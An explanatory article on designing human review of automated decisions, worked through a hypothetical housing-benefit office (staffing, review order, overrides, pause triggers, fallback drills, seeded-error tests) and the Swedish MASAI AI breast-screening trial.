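This is a definition, not an experimental finding, and it deliberately does not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, since that depends on the setting. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, knowledge and self-control. An employer that withholds any of these therefore has little ground for blaming the reviewer when an error gets through. The EDPS adopts much the same conditions and adds that individual reviewers should not bear sole responsibility for meeting them.

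Suppose a city office introduces software that handles 500 housing-benefit cases a day. Seven steps would give its caseworkers a reasonable chance of meeting the four conditions.

### 1. List the decisions and the old checks

The office first lists every outcome the software will determine, including those staff may not think of as decisions, such as suspending a payment while somebody investigates.

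The office then finds out what caseworkers did before automation by sitting with them and reading their case notes, because the job description will leave much of it out. Perhaps they phoned the landlord when the rent on the form differed from the lease, or held back refusal letters during a postal strike. The office decides whether the software, a reviewer or somebody else will do each of these tasks, or whether to drop it, so that none is dropped by accident.

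Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting human oversight. It covers the task (its goals and risks, the software's known failures, and how much discretion staff have) and the oversight of that task (who watches for what, how often, and what they may do about it). They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two people shared oversight of the system and that each might leave it to the other. The researchers did not measure whether oversight improved afterwards.

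### 2. Assign each decision a form of review

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases and change the software or the workflow. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties.

At the housing office, a caseworker who finds that the software has misread a lease corrects that case. A team leader who sees 12 such corrections in a week gets the supplier to repair the document reader. A compliance officer checks that applicants receive the notices the law requires. One person can work in several of these layers, but a caseworker who spots a problem they can't fix must know whom to tell.

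The office could assign its decisions like this:

| Decision | Cases a day | Form of review | Minutes per check | Minutes a day |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Stop a current payment | 20 | Caseworker decides before the payment stops | 30 | 600 |
| Refuse an application | 100 | Caseworker decides before the letter goes out | 15 | 1,500 |
| Grant an application | 380 | Random sample of 15, decided again from the documents | 20 | 300 |
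| Answer an appeal | 5 | A different caseworker, who can speak to the applicant | 60 | 300 |

These proportions can change. The EDPS recommends checking more cases when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the findings to update both the system and the training. After a software update, for instance, the office might double its sample of grants for a month.

### 3. Staff for the minutes a real check takes

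The office should base the minutes in the table on measurements. It can give experienced caseworkers a set of files, some with known errors, and record how long they need to find the errors. It should not plan staffing around quick checks that miss the errors.

The work in the table takes 2,700 minutes a day, or 6.4 people working 420 minutes each. If caseworkers also spend two minutes on each proposed stoppage or refusal writing down their own answer before they see the software's, the total rises to 2,940 minutes, or seven people. If holidays, illness and training take up a fifth of staff time, the office needs to employ nine.

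Suppose the budget covers only five caseworkers, of whom four are at work on an average day. Together they have 1,680 minutes. Stoppages, appeals and the sample of grants take 1,240 of these, which leaves enough time to check about 26 of the 100 refusals. It would be more honest to review 26 properly and treat the other 74 as automated decisions, with whatever safeguards the law then requires, than to look at all 100 for four minutes each, as the manager will be tempted to do. In Britain, refusals that caseworkers only glanced at would probably fail the ICO's test for meaningful human involvement anyway.

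Allotting enough hours for review isn't sufficient if the work exhausts the reviewers. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators, who often have to judge distressing material within seconds and without psychological support. It counts stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours among the foundations of oversight. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people wanted to feel they contributed something and to compare notes with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to research on job design, which finds that people need stimulation, mastery and some control over their work, as well as tolerable demands.

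Auditing the sample of grants also gives caseworkers variety and practice, because they have to do the old job in full to decide 15 cases a day from the original documents. Rotating everyone through the audit would cost nothing extra.

### 4. Give reviewers the evidence, and ask for their answer first

Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether information is available to the reviewer, whether the reviewer can notice it, and whether they can interpret it correctly. At the housing office, the reviewer must be able to open the lease and payslips with one click, not just see the figures the software extracted from them. The screen can place a figure next to the document it came from, so that a mismatch stands out. Written guidance can specify how large a difference in rent must be to matter.

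Reviewers must be able to change a decision before it takes effect. If the software sends a refusal letter before the caseworker opens the file, the override button is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Having a real choice may also affect how people see their job. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed under participants' oversight. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how people felt, so it doesn't establish that a real choice helps them catch more errors.

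The evidence is better on the order in which reviewers see information. Once people have seen a machine's answer, they anchor on it and pay more attention to evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before their final decision partly countered this effect, although people liked the system less. A stricter version hides the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent.

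If the record shows that a caseworker's first answer differed from the software's in 50 cases and that the caseworker switched to the software's answer in 40 of them, a colleague can later check how many of those 40 changes were right. An ordinary approval log doesn't allow this check because it contains only the final answer.

The two minutes per case assumed above cover only the time to write down a first answer. To reach a serious answer, the caseworker has to work through the documents, so this kind of review can take nearly as long as deciding without software. The office should therefore reserve it for stoppages and refusals.

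Training also has some experimental support. The EDPS advises showing reviewers examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them, and cites research in which people who had encountered failures during training showed less automation bias. Training should also tell reviewers which kind of mistake to watch for most, since the consequences range from annoying a customer with a false fraud alarm to missing a cancer in breast screening, which can kill the patient.

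The EDPS also recommends that a second person confirm critical decisions. That person can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without seeing it. Separate judgement seems better, since someone checking a decision can approve it without examining the case, just as the first reviewer can. But a second crew member didn't help in Skitka's cockpit experiment, and people who share a blind spot will miss the same errors. A separate second judgement of the 20 stoppages would take another 600 minutes a day, or 1.4 more people at work. The office would probably gain more by spending that time on refusals.

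### 5. Protect overrides

Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make reviewers more attentive, but warn that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. The housing office can make the effort equal by requiring the same short note for approvals and overrides, naming the document that decided the case. If each note takes half a minute, the team's 120 notes a day will take an hour in total.

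The office also needs a written rule that a reasoned override won't count against a caseworker, even if the software turns out to have been right. It has to drop targets for closed cases, or at least exclude reviewed cases from them, because the targets would undo the rule. When an error gets through, the EDPS wants an investigation into why the system and procedures allowed it, not only why the reviewer failed to stop it.

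Some review jobs combine duties that conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must hire the best candidates and also guard against unfair rejections by the software, but whose only remedy is to invite people who look less suitable. A caseworker who is also responsible for the housing office's monthly spending has a similar reason to let refusals stand. The simplest solution is to give the two duties to different people.

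The argument for these protections rests more on experience in places such as Poland's job centres than on experiments. The protections could also lead to more mistaken overrides. The office should therefore have someone re-examine a share of the overrides and discuss the interesting ones at a regular meeting, so that caseworkers can learn from each other's reasons.

### 6. Name who can stop the system

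Whenever the software is running, one named person on duty should be able to pause it without asking permission. Gaube and colleagues point out that this person needs the skill and willingness to act as well as the authority, and that the action must be feasible at that moment. Their hospital example divides the power sensibly. A radiologist can override one AI result, while a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected conditions, inform the technical team and report the fault to the vendor. The rest of the service continues during the suspension.

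The housing office could likewise pause refusals while grants go on. It helps to set the trigger in advance, because staff who must decide in the moment whether things are bad enough tend to wait. Suppose caseworkers normally override 5 percent of the 100 daily refusals. If the refusals are independent, caseworkers will override 12 or more on only about one working day in 230. A rule that pauses refusals after 12 overrides in a day would therefore cause roughly one false alarm a year. If a fault made another 20 of the refusals wrong each day and caseworkers caught about half of them, the rule would probably pause refusals on the first day.

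This trigger depends on caseworkers noticing the fault, so the office also needs one that doesn't rely on them, such as a pause whenever the software proposes twice the usual number of refusals. A second person should have to agree to the restart, because the person under pressure to clear the backlog may be too quick to believe the fault has gone.

### 7. Rehearse the fallback

If the software stops, seven caseworkers have 2,940 minutes a day between them. At 40 minutes for an application from scratch, they can decide about 73 of the usual 480. The fallback plan has to specify which applications come first, such as those from people facing eviction or without any income. Current payments should continue until a caseworker can review them, so that a breakdown doesn't cut off anyone's rent.

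The EDPS uses the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 to show what can happen without such preparation. Ice briefly blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had too little training in flying by hand in that situation and failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died.

In a drill, the office picks a morning, pauses the software and works by hand. It measures how long it took to pause the software after the first warning, how many cases the staff completed and how many they got wrong. A half-day drill every three months takes nine people a total of 18 working days a year, or about 1 percent of their time. Drills carry some risk, as Knight Capital's leftover test data showed, so the plan should end with a check that everything is back to normal.

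### Testing the reviewers

Even with all seven steps in place, reviewers may still miss most errors. The office can test for this with seeded cases, which are files that contain a known error but look like any others in the queue. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS presents it as a way to keep reviewers attentive, so seeded cases can serve as training as well as a test.

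Suppose the housing office plants one wrong refusal a day for 40 working days, and its caseworkers catch 22 of the 40. The catch rate is 55 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 70 percent. This is precise enough to rule out that they catch nearly all wrong refusals or almost none. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 380 planted cases, or 19 months at this rate.

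The results are a poor measure of individual performance. A caseworker who catches four of eight seeded cases could have a true catch rate anywhere from 16 to 84 percent, so a ranking based on such figures would mostly reflect luck. Ranking staff this way would also give them a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

The errors planted in the review queue should come from real failures, such as refusals that applicants overturned on appeal, because invented errors are often easier to spot. Whoever plants them must keep a list and remove each case before a letter goes out. The queue also needs some correct cases that look odd, to show whether caseworkers have become suspicious of everything.

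An audit of approved cases measures the errors that remain. A daily sample of 15 grants adds up to 300 over four weeks. If the auditors find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, because at a higher rate a sample of that size would be error-free less than one time in twenty. The office makes 7,600 grants in that time, so a rate just below 1 percent would still mean about 75 wrong ones. A clean audit also doesn't prove that human review works, because the software had approved these grants without a caseworker looking at them.

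The two tests are most useful together. Over the same 40 days, the caseworkers review 4,000 real refusals and override 200. Re-examination shows that 160 of the overrides corrected an error and 40 reversed a correct refusal. If the caseworkers catch 55 percent of errors, the software must have made about 290, of which they missed about 130. An audit of 300 refusals they upheld should then turn up about ten errors.

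If it finds 30, the real errors are harder to catch than the planted ones, and the true catch rate is nearer 30 percent. Either way, the office has estimates of the software's error rate, the catch rate and the rate of spoiled decisions. It can put these into the break-even formula to see whether reviewing refusals is worthwhile. In this example it is, because the caseworkers correct four times as many decisions as they spoil. Deciding the 300 refusals again takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

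Neither test will find a kind of error that nobody has thought of. The EDPS therefore recommends easy ways for the people affected to report problems, and regular outside audits of both the reviewers' work and the software. It also discusses proposals to rotate auditors and publish the results of oversight tests, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the organisation's claims. The EDPS warns that even these measures may achieve little where the organisation's habits are biased.

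### A redesigned workflow in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a review process that its designers had rebuilt around AI software. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either this double reading or the new procedure with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

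In the new procedure, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of examinations. The software also marked suspicious spots in examinations that scored 8 or more, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

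The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, which Hernström and colleagues intended as a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know that cancer is likely in a group of images, and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is rare. The design thus drew some benefit from the low-prevalence effect by concentrating the likely cancers in a small group of images that got twice the attention.

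| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. The 44 percent figure doesn't directly measure the hours they saved.

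Finding more cancers at screening could be misleading if the extra ones were harmless, or if the procedure missed dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12 percent lower with AI. That difference could be chance, because the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. But the researchers had set out to show that the rate was at most 20 percent higher with AI, and the result met that standard. Screening with AI also detected 80.5 percent of all cancers, against 73.8 percent for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer.

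The radiologists used their own judgment. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and they had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9 percent. Hernström and colleagues regard these rejections as essential to keeping false alarms low.

The trial also had a fallback. Radiologists gave the standard reading to the 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse. They could do so easily because they still used that procedure every day for the half of the trial that did not use the software.

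The trial tested the whole package, so we can't tell how much the hidden marks, the sorting by risk or the software each contributed. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary that used AI in other ways and found that detection rose by only 4 to 5 percent. They suggest that both the software and its place in the workflow may explain the difference. In ScreenTrustCAD, for example, the AI acted as an independent third reader whose results the radiologists couldn't see, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI gave a case a high enough score, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

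Practice may also have improved the results. Detection was about 20 percent higher with AI in a first analysis of about 80,000 women, and 29 percent higher in the final analysis. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more, though chance could also explain the increase. An office that tests a new review role in its first month may therefore underestimate how well it will work.

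### What an office can copy

Several features of MASAI would be hard to reproduce in a benefits or claims office. The trial compared the software with reading by two experts, and a radiologist still read every image, so the software replaced a second opinion rather than the only one. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists read more than 3,500 examinations a year in their regular work. The image contained everything they needed to make a judgment, whereas a housing file may be missing a crucial document.

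The consequences of an error also differ. A woman called back by mistake after cancer screening has further tests, which normally correct the error. A family wrongly refused housing benefit gets a letter, and the refusal stands unless somebody appeals. The hospital later finds out which readings were wrong from biopsies and the cancer registry, while an office rarely finds out which refusals were wrong. The incentives differ too, since a screening programme is meant to find cancer, while an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim.

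Even for screening, the evidence has limits. The trial used one brand of software and one make of X-ray machine in a country that calls back few women after screening. Sánchez notes that none of its analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

An office can copy the method more easily than the result. The housing office could randomly assign its proposed refusals to the old review or the new one, then have caseworkers who don't know the earlier outcomes decide the cases again from the documents. It would need about 1,500 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in wrong refusals from 5 to 3 percent. At 100 refusals a day, it could collect these in six weeks. Deciding all 3,000 again, at 20 minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, which is a lot for one city but not for a national agency that plans to use the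 procedure for millions of people.
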